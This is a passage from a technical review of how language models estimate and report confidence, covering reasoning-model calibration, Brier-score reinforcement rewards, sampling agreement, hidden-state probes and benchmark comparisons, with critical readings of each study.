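In a larger study, Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Across six datasets, the reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't account for GLM-Z1's better scores on one set of factual questions, where it was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

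To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, they took the model Podolak and Verma had studied, edited the model's chains of thought, and asked it again for its answer and confidence. The table gives results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
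| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the model's discussion of its own confidence made little difference. Removing the alternatives it had considered did much more harm, which fits the idea that exploring other answers is useful in itself. Removing the cautious phrases raised AUROC. Without them, the model stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence. The answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so the ranking improved while calibration got worse.

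Models without reasoning training also gave more accurate confidence estimates when Yoon and colleagues added three examples of such reasoning to the prompt. For GLM-4, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to chains that the model had already finished, calibration did not reliably improve. This is compatible with the results of Podolak and Verma, whose largest gains came from the first few hundred tokens, when the model went from no reasoning to some. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also cites work by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning could make models more overconfident.

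### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes outputs like those that received a high reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and any confidence the model states doesn't affect the reward.

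Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the Brier score:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%.

Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time. Its average reward depends on the confidence it states.

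| Stated confidence | Average reward, right/wrong only | Average reward with the calibration term |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At 60%, for instance, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which leaves 0.36. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many natural-looking penalties lack it. If the penalty were the plain gap between q and c instead of its square, the average penalty in this example would be 0.48 at 60% confidence and 0.40 at 100%, so training would encourage overconfidence.

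The formula also shows why the model gains nothing by giving bad answers on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by answering every question with nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average. Since p² rises with p, the answer most likely to be right always earns the highest average reward.

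This depends on the penalty having a limit. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error grows without bound. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately nonsensical answer given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict when the model trained on the right/wrong reward would be correct. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

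| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right/wrong reward and a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first row looks like the result of stating 100% confidence every time, because the ECE equals the error rate and the AUROC is exactly at chance. The model trained on the right/wrong reward wrote only about 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, so it probably had little chance to consider alternatives. This may explain why Yoon and colleagues had good results with reasoning models while this model did not.

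The calibration term fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting alone did far less. Asking the model trained on the right/wrong reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward still had an ECE of only 0.09 when the researchers stopped it from writing such an analysis.

Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may come from the model simply learning to state low confidence whenever a paragraph seems to be missing. The other datasets are a better test, and the ECE on them is still large, at 0.21. On those datasets the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. Researchers had already seen this inconsistency in 2023.

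Results on maths were more mixed. After a model was trained on maths problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on maths, well below the classifier's 0.78. Briefly training the model on example analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before the reinforcement learning closed that gap, but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of a correctness reward and a Brier penalty. It also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, whereas Damani and colleagues score only the final number.

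### Teaching a model to report the results of sampling

If a model could learn to state in one run the confidence that ten samples would indicate, users would get much of the benefit of sampling without running the model ten times. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a pre-registered study, publishing the method and the criteria for success before collecting the results.

He sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and counted how many were right. He used the count to set a target confidence, from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that target. He kept only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

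The attempt failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter was probably the cause. Gemma had given ten right answers to 48% of the original questions and none to 36%, with few in between. Removing the questions it got wrong therefore removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so it could fit its training data by writing 95% every time.

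Cacioli then restored the 893 missing questions and trained the model again, a change he hadn't planned in advance. AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when he shuffled the targets between questions as a control, so the improvement depended on the right pairing of questions and targets, not just on learning a new format. The trained model also did better than the entropy of its first answer token, which had an AUROC of 0.701 before training.

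The model now gave only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, so the model could separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones but exaggerated the difference. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7%. It fell just as far when the training data contained only right answers, so the wrong answers he put back can't be the main reason for the drop.

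A more basic problem with describing this as teaching a model its own sampling agreement is that Cacioli's targets count right answers, which requires an answer key. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its sampling agreement would be 100%, but the target would be 5%. The training is therefore closer to that of P(IK) or a correctness classifier, with the prediction written out as text. The same problem affects his claim that the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999. A score that uses the answer key will separate right answers from wrong ones, and no user could compute it for a new question.

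On MMLU, which wasn't used in training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is surprising for a model trained only on trivia. The two versions wrote their answers in different formats and needed different programs to read them, so this result needs repeating. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. It gives the improvement on TriviaQA as 0.168, but the two AUROCs differ by 0.220. The study still makes a good case that a model can't learn to express doubt from examples that contain almost none.

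### Sampling first, then asking

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers in addition to the one being judged and uses DeBERTa to group them all by meaning, much as semantic entropy does. Its grouping rule is looser, so two answers can share a group if neither contradicts the other. Each group then becomes an option in a multiple-choice question put to the model, with "None of the above" added at the end.

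For the Chipmunks question, the options would be (A) David Seville, (B) Walt Disney, (C) Chuck Jones and (D) None of the above. The confidence in Seville is the probability that the model gives to the letter A. The prompt doesn't include how often each answer came up. The model might give Seville a probability of 0.9, although only 70% of the samples named him, or it might compare the options and favor a better answer that came up less often.

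The team tested seven Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models. Semantic entropy and the hybrid each used four samples in addition to the answer being judged.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.92–0.94 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81–0.86 | 0.72–0.79 |
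| P(True) | 0.74–0.89 | 0.61–0.80 |

With only two extra samples, the hybrid's scores were within about 0.01 of these. The hybrid was also better calibrated than P(True) for every model on both datasets, as measured by the Brier score.

Both steps contribute. With eight extra samples, Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.940 on TriviaQA. When Cao and colleagues skipped the grouping and listed every sample as a separate option, the AUROC fell to 0.874, below the 0.890 of plain P(True). The probability of the right answer was then split among its different wordings, as it is in the entropy over strings. The Anthropic researchers could show the model repeated samples without this harm because they asked it to judge whether one answer was true or false, rather than to choose among all of them.

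These results probably make P(True) look weaker than it can be. Several of the models were base versions with no chat training, and the Anthropic paper had found worked examples important for such models. The comparison also doesn't include confidence stated as a percentage, so it can't show whether the hybrid beats asking the model for a percentage after it has reasoned. The method needs token probabilities.

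The hybrid works least well when a model repeats the same error in every sample. The multiple-choice question then has only the wrong answer and "None of the above", so it is little more than P(True) with different labels, and the model may be unlikely to choose the second option. The base models in these tests may have repeated answers less often than chat models do. But if the right answer appears even once among the samples, the model can compare it with the wrong one, which neither semantic entropy nor plain P(True) allows.

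## What does a stated confidence reflect inside the model?

A stated confidence such as "90%" could reflect how probable the answer's tokens were, a new judgement made when the prompt asks for one, or something else, such as how likely the model is to stick with its answer. Comparing stated confidence with whether the answers were correct can't distinguish these possibilities, so several researchers have read or altered models' hidden states to find out what affects the stated number.

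### When the model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, using TriviaQA. Their prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer and a new line, followed by a request for one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The last token of the prompt is a colon, after which the model writes its rating.

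The newline after the answer is important because the model has processed the question and answer by then, but not the request for a rating. The model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so if a confidence signal is already present at the newline, the request can't have caused it.

The team averaged Gemma's hidden states at the newline over 25 answers it had rated almost certain and over 25 it had given no chance, then took the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference can't simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the newline raised the stated confidence for new questions, and subtracting it lowered the confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same kind of steering worked at the final colon, but only at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline, so the changes in confidence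 weren't due to a general disturbance.

Steering shows that a hidden state can change the rating, but the model might not normally use that state. To test this, the team replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, and Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. Restoring the newline's original hidden state in a single layer partly restored the original rating. In the reverse test, they left the answer intact and replaced only the newline's state with an average, which disrupted part of the ratings.

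The hidden state at the newline might still hold the content of the answer instead of a confidence signal. To rule this out, the team moved that state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence answer's rating. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, which served as a control for the disturbance that any state from another question causes.

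The last set of tests blocked information from passing between chosen tokens. Blocking it from the question or the answer to the final colon changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. With a short prompt, blocking it from the newline to the colon changed about 21%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores its confidence beside the answer and retrieves it when asked, rather than computing it on request.

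The evidence for a stored signal is good, but the model may do more than retrieve it. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the newline had no effect, perhaps because the signal could also pass through the hundred or so tokens in between. Those tokens come after the request has begun, so the model could be evaluating the answer afresh at some of them. Gemma was also reading an answer from an earlier run, labelled as its own, rather than writing one. The tests therefore show that it evaluates an answer before being asked to, but not necessarily while writing it.

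The newline had similar effects in Qwen2.5-7B, with percentages instead of phrases, and on maths and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, replacing the newline's state did not disrupt the ratings. Information about confidence built up over the model's reasoning text instead, so the model could probably retrieve it from other places.

### Is it only a readout of token probability?

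Kumaran and colleagues tested how well the probabilities of an answer's tokens predict Gemma's stated confidence. Six summaries of these probabilities, including the average and minimum log probability, together explained only 10% of the variation in its ratings, which suggests that stated confidence is not a readout of token probability. The hidden state at the newline explained a further 38%. Altering the hidden state just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating.

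The team sees this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Yet the ratings were slightly worse at detecting errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result. In multiple-choice tests of the same model, the hidden state just before the answer predicted stated confidence well beyond what calibrated token probability could explain, but it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Much of what a stated confidence reflects must therefore be something other than evidence about correctness.

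### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that this extra content is a readiness to commit. In the experiment, a model first answers a question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence in the answer. A third prompt shows the question and answer again and asks the model to either show the answer to a fictitious user or abstain and reply "I don't know". Choosing to show the answer counts as commitment. The test doesn't cover whether the model would defend its answer against a challenge.

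The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all answering without reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version of MMLU, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran converted to four options. Across the eight model-dataset pairs, the ratings' AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for predicting the later choice than for predicting correctness. For the calibrated probability of the chosen option, the typical difference was only 0.02.

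That gap could arise even if a model's confidence is nothing more than a rough estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below some cut-off, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly and correctness much less well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, and tested what was left.

The analysis starts with the model's scores for the options at the token where it answers. Kumaran divides them by a temperature fitted on separate questions, so that the resulting probabilities match accuracy as closely as possible. This gives a calibrated probability p for the chosen option. Then, over all the questions for one model and dataset, he fits a straight line:

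stated confidence = a + b·p + remainder

Suppose the line predicts a stated confidence of 70% for an answer. If the model states 85%, the remainder is +0.15, and if it states 50%, the remainder is −0.20. The remainder is uncorrelated with p by construction. Kumaran computed how well it predicts each outcome, then removed from p the part that stated confidence accounts for and tested what was left in the same way. The table gives median AUROCs over the eight combinations.

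| What is left | Predicting correctness | Predicting the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with option probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted the later choice in all eight combinations, but its AUROC for correctness ranged from only 0.40 to 0.58. On SimpleQA, Kumaran also controlled for whether the answer was right and for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs. Adding difficulty made almost no difference, so the remainder isn't just a response to hard questions. The basic gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness also remained with a more neutral prompt, although GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

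Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. This follows only if the noise affects the rating but not the later choice. Both prompts show the model the same question and answer and in effect ask whether the answer is good. If the model overrates the same wrong answer both times, that mistake ends up in the remainder, where it predicts that the model will commit but does not predict correctness, as in the table.

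The results therefore show that the rating and the later choice share something unrelated to correctness, which could be a readiness to commit or a repeated misjudgement of the answer. Giving errors more serious consequences might separate these explanations, because it should reduce a readiness to commit but not a belief that the answer is correct. Either way, users have reason not to read the rating as a probability of being right.

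The gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was similar in four reasoning models, with a median of 0.16 over 16 combinations. The residual analysis is harder to apply to these models because the final token is often nearly certain once a model has reasoned to an answer. Their stated confidence predicted correctness better than option probability did in four of seven comparisons.

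Gemma 4's hidden states are consistent with its behaviour. Kumaran trained two probes on the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the offer to abstain. One probe predicted whether the model would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of option probability also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained.

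A further hint comes from *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), which applied the logit lens to a confidence direction in Olmo 3 32B. The high end was associated with words such as "flawless", and the low end with "questionable" as well as "However" and "But", which often begin a change of course. The low end was also associated with "Therefore" and "Thus", so the direction isn't purely a signal to abandon an answer.

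### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

If stated confidence faithfully reported an internal estimate of accuracy, probes for the two should pick up much the same information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested this in base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. One probe predicted how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, using the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another predicted the confidence number the model would state, using the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked it to rate its chances without solving the problem.

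On new questions, the two probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. But their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to report its confidence accurately but fails to use it when it writes the number.

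A cosine near 0 is weaker evidence than it seems. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a cosine close to 0. Two probes with a cosine of exactly 0 can also make identical predictions, for example when two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together and each probe reads a different one.

Miao and Ungar recognized this problem and compared whole sets of directions. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy from the hidden states, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed ten directions for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. These checks are better evidence that the two signals are largely separate in these models. Some overlap remains, since the most closely related combinations of the two sets had correlations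 mostly between 0.23 and 0.36.

The relation also depends on the prompt and on how the directions are found. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average hidden states as the directions, instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26 for the prompt that asked only for a rating and fell as low as −0.63 for a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution together. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But that prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the hidden states before the model had written anything, so reasoning about the problem can't yet have interfered.

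Separate directions imply that the stated number can change without any change in ability. Steering moved Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% up to 99% or down to 23%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question, and the ECE of Mistral's stated confidence fell from 0.351 to 0.033. This correction is useful, but the accuracy information came from the probe, so a system could skip the steering and print the probe's estimate directly.

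### Does the model know what a probe can read?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about a model trained to forecast news events, describing its overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is built on Qwen3-8B. It reads a question with some retrieved articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. Across 3,020 forecasts, those stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe that read the model's hidden states late in the reasoning.

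The AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758 do not support that reading for this model. The probe was no better than the stated probability at telling good forecasts from bad ones, but it was better calibrated because it had been trained on marked forecasts. A simple table that mapped a stated 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would correct much of the error without using hidden states. When the team removed or added an article, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time, which also suggests that they draw on much the same information.

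The forecasting test had no such rescaled baseline, but a test on competition maths did. In the maths test, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 after rescaling, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better than any other score tested, with an AUROC of 0.929. Token probability was second, with 0.865.

Rescaling can't explain that lead, or the one for GLM-4.5-Air, a larger Zhipu AI model with no special training in forecasting. AUROC was 0.691 for its stated probabilities and 0.783 for the probe. The probe still led when the team excluded cases where the reasoning had already mentioned a probability. For a smaller GLM model, the lead under a similar check was too uncertain to rule out zero. So hidden states sometimes contain information about correctness that the stated number lacks.

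Even then, the strongest objection to "the model knows but does not say" still applies. A probe learns from marked answers how likely an answer is to be correct given each pattern in the hidden states, and the model may have no such estimate. For example, the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when its articles contained the correct answer and only 26% to 33% when they didn't. Its hidden states probably encode whether an article names a plausible candidate. A probe trained on thousands of resolved questions can learn that such forecasts usually come true, even if nothing in the model represents that fact.

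The timing of the signal strengthens this objection. Probes applied at the end of the forecasting prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. They therefore mostly detected a property of the question and its articles. Seo, Lee and Yeo's small text encoder could also predict Llama 3's success from the question alone, without access to Llama 3's internal state.

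Showing that a model knows something in a stronger sense would require evidence that it uses the information, which a probe cannot provide. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from the token after the newline, even though steering and swapping there had no effect on the rating. Miao and Ungar steered the direction for stated confidence but only read the one for accuracy, so they did not test whether the model uses the accuracy direction.

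The best evidence that a model uses information its stated confidence omits comes from Kumaran's reverse analysis. The part of option probability that stated confidence leaves out predicted both correctness and whether the model would abstain, and steering along the corresponding direction changed Gemma 4's abstentions. Gemma 4 therefore seems to act on some of this omitted information about its answers, which is closely tied to the probabilities of the answer options. Anyone with access to token probabilities can read those without a probe.

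## Which estimate works best on the same questions?

On the same questions, sampling usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but it takes about ten times as much compute. A probe can do nearly as well as sampling with almost no extra compute, provided its training data resemble the questions it is used on.

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before comparing the three signals. They tested their five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions, for 30 pairings of model and question set. Three sets test factual recall: SimpleQA, PopQA questions about popular subjects, and PopQA questions about obscure ones. The other three test reasoning: GSM8K school word problems, easier MATH problems, and harder MATH problems. The table covers the 842 test questions that had all three signals. Its last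 row shows a forecast that gives every answer a 28% chance of being correct, which is the overall accuracy.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| 28% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

The probe falls between the other two signals on all three measures. It reaches about four-fifths of sampling agreement's resolution with a single pass over the prompt. This fits how the probe was trained, which was to predict whether samples would disagree.

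The comparison probably makes stated confidence look better than it is. The researchers excluded it wherever a model used fewer than three distinct levels, and only 10 of the 30 pairings had all three signals. They also used marked answers to rescale the signals separately for each pairing, which a user without such answers couldn't do. The rescaling raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because the rescaled scores reflected how hard each question set was for each model.

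### Sampling against stated confidence

Stated confidence can change a lot with the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for it as a percentage, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last form, models scored 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one and scored 0 for a pass. Rank correlations between the three forms ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would never pass. The models stated confidence of 90% or more in 87% of their replies, yet passed on 27% of those questions.

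Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tested longer answers. Twelve open models wrote out their reasoning on questions from seven science and maths datasets, ten times per prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses. Sampling agreement was the only one of four methods that matched how often the answers were right. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and had no meaningful relation to correctness in the ordinary instruction-tuned models. It did somewhat better in reasoning models, most clearly in OpenAI's gpt-oss family on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in several models. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion calls the methods it criticizes "well calibrated". This must be a slip, because the results point the other way.)

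The study's design somewhat favors sampling agreement. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and Müller and colleagues scored all ten responses, including those in the minority. If eight responses call an option correct and two call it incorrect, the eight get a score of 0.8 and the two get 0.2. Exactly one group is right, so accuracy at 0.2 is one minus accuracy at 0.8. A system that shows users only the most common answer has no use for the minority's score. The study also left out semantic entropy. The researchers treat it as a method for single claims, and they say splitting long answers into claims and checking each one would have taken too many resources. They add that earlier tests of it had covered only short factual answers and had not assessed calibration.

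The advantage of sampling may grow with model size. Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025). Their main comparison covers token probability, a stated percentage and hedging, which each need only one run. For the hedging score, a second model reads the answer and judges how sure it sounds from words such as "probably". Hedging did best on average, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. For the Qwen3 models, they also drew ten more answers per question and counted how many agreed with the first. The table gives AUROCs for four of these models.

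| Model | Stated percentage | Token probability | Hedging | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Hedging has its highest AUROC in the smallest model, but this has little to do with self-knowledge. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of doubt. The second model that rated the replies tended to score these as unsure, and many of them were wrong. Tao and colleagues call the AUROC gain from sampling marginal, which is fair for the 8-billion-parameter model (0.734 against 0.732 for hedging) but not for the largest model in the table, where the gain is 0.11.

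### Probes against the other two

The probe that Ghosh and colleagues trained reads only the prompt, so it might succeed just by recognizing certain kinds of question. To check this, they trained another classifier for the same task using only the words of each question, represented with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives rarer words more weight. In 9 of 11 factual-recall tests, this classifier did at least as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC reached 0.65.

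The study kept only tests in which the probe beat the word-based classifier at some layer, so the probe was guaranteed to lead in all 11 tests at its best layer. Its average AUROC there was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the classifier. The evidence from GSM8K is more convincing. Its questions are much alike, and the words alone gave AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.63, while the probe reached 0.68 to 0.75. The hidden states therefore carried information about reasoning problems that the words did not. On factual recall, much of the signal was available from the words, which agrees with what Seo, Lee and Yeo found when they predicted correctness with a small text encoder.

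Probes have a larger lead in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which studies judge models. A judge reads a question and two responses, reasons about them and picks the better one. The estimate is the probability that its verdict is right. The researchers trained a linear probe for each judge on the hidden state at the last token, to minimize the Brier score. They drew the training data from a collection of about 23,000 response pairs, then tested the probes on held-out pairs and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the range of ECEs for six judges built on Llama and Qwen models.

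| Method | Held-out pairs with a known right answer | JudgeBench (new and hard) | RewardBench (new and easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07–0.21 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Sampling agreement, ten samples | 0.13–0.26 | 0.12–0.28 | 0.03–0.25 |
| Probe | 0.02–0.08 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.07–0.19 |

The probe does clearly better in the first two columns, but it was the only method trained on marked verdicts. Rescaling the other two scores with the same verdicts might have closed much of the gap. AUROC is a fairer test because rescaling doesn't change it. On JudgeBench, the average AUROC over seven judges was 0.616 for the probe, 0.607 for semantic entropy and 0.604 for stated confidence. With 620 items, the AUROC for one judge has a standard error of about 0.02, so the three methods nearly tied, and none was far above chance.

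The probe may also have used stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues told every judge to express its uncertainty before giving a verdict, partly so that the probe could detect the hedging.

### Why the rankings conflict

Some studies disagree because they measure different things. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared four methods on Llama 3.2 3B. On three of their four datasets, the method with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE. The table gives results for two datasets.

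| Method | TriviaQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, ECE | GSM8K, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.700 | 0.309 | 0.548 | 0.335 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five answers | 0.690 | 0.233 | 0.736 | 0.145 |
| Similarity of five samples | 0.793 | 0.134 | not reported | not reported |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.104 |
| CoCoA | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.786 | 0.081 |

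CoCoA multiplies the negative log-probability of an answer by the answer's average difference in meaning from ten other samples. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 and an average difference of 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.3, or 0.21. If every sample repeats the answer, the second factor is close to zero and so is the product, however improbable the tokens were. CoCoA therefore can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. On TriviaQA, keeping only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 still raised accuracy from 61% to 87%, but it also removed nearly half the answers.

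Tao and colleagues found the same disagreement between measures across their 80 models. For hedging, a model's ECE barely predicted its AUROC. The estimate that comes out best in a paper can therefore depend on whether the paper reports ECE or AUROC.

Answer length matters most for methods based on token probabilities. The probability of the whole answer did well in the table because the final answers were short. Müller and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability, which multiplies together a confidence score for each token. A 500-token response with a confidence of 0.99 for every token would score below 0.01. The scores fell towards zero for long responses and had no meaningful relation to correctness. Length may also hurt P(True). The researchers suspect that a model is already committed to one line of reasoning when it evaluates the result. Semantic entropy's clear lead in the *Nature*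 study, by contrast, came from one-sentence answers.

The methods compared in one table may not have scored the same answers. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' TriviaQA results, the answers with a stated confidence were right 50% of the time and those scored by their probability were right 61% of the time, so part of the gap in AUROC could come from the difference between the two sets of answers. Tao and colleagues dropped replies that their software couldn't read, which was 17% on average and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Dropping these replies would make a model look better if it failed to state a confidence on hard questions.

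Errors in the marking can also favor one task over another. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 marks by hand and disagreed with five, all correct maths answers that the software had rejected because of their formatting. They found no such errors in factual recall, so a confidence score would look slightly worse on maths than it should. In one part of the judge study, a verdict counted as "correct" if it matched a human's preference, so a judge that splits its votes on a pair may be reflecting a real difference in taste. On this part, a simple majority vote over ten samples was slightly better calibrated than the probe for both Qwen judges.

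Results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. In tests by Tao and colleagues, stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.525 for Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) and 0.676 for Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). Someone who tested only the older model would conclude that asking for a percentage is useless, but it seems a fair option with the newer one.

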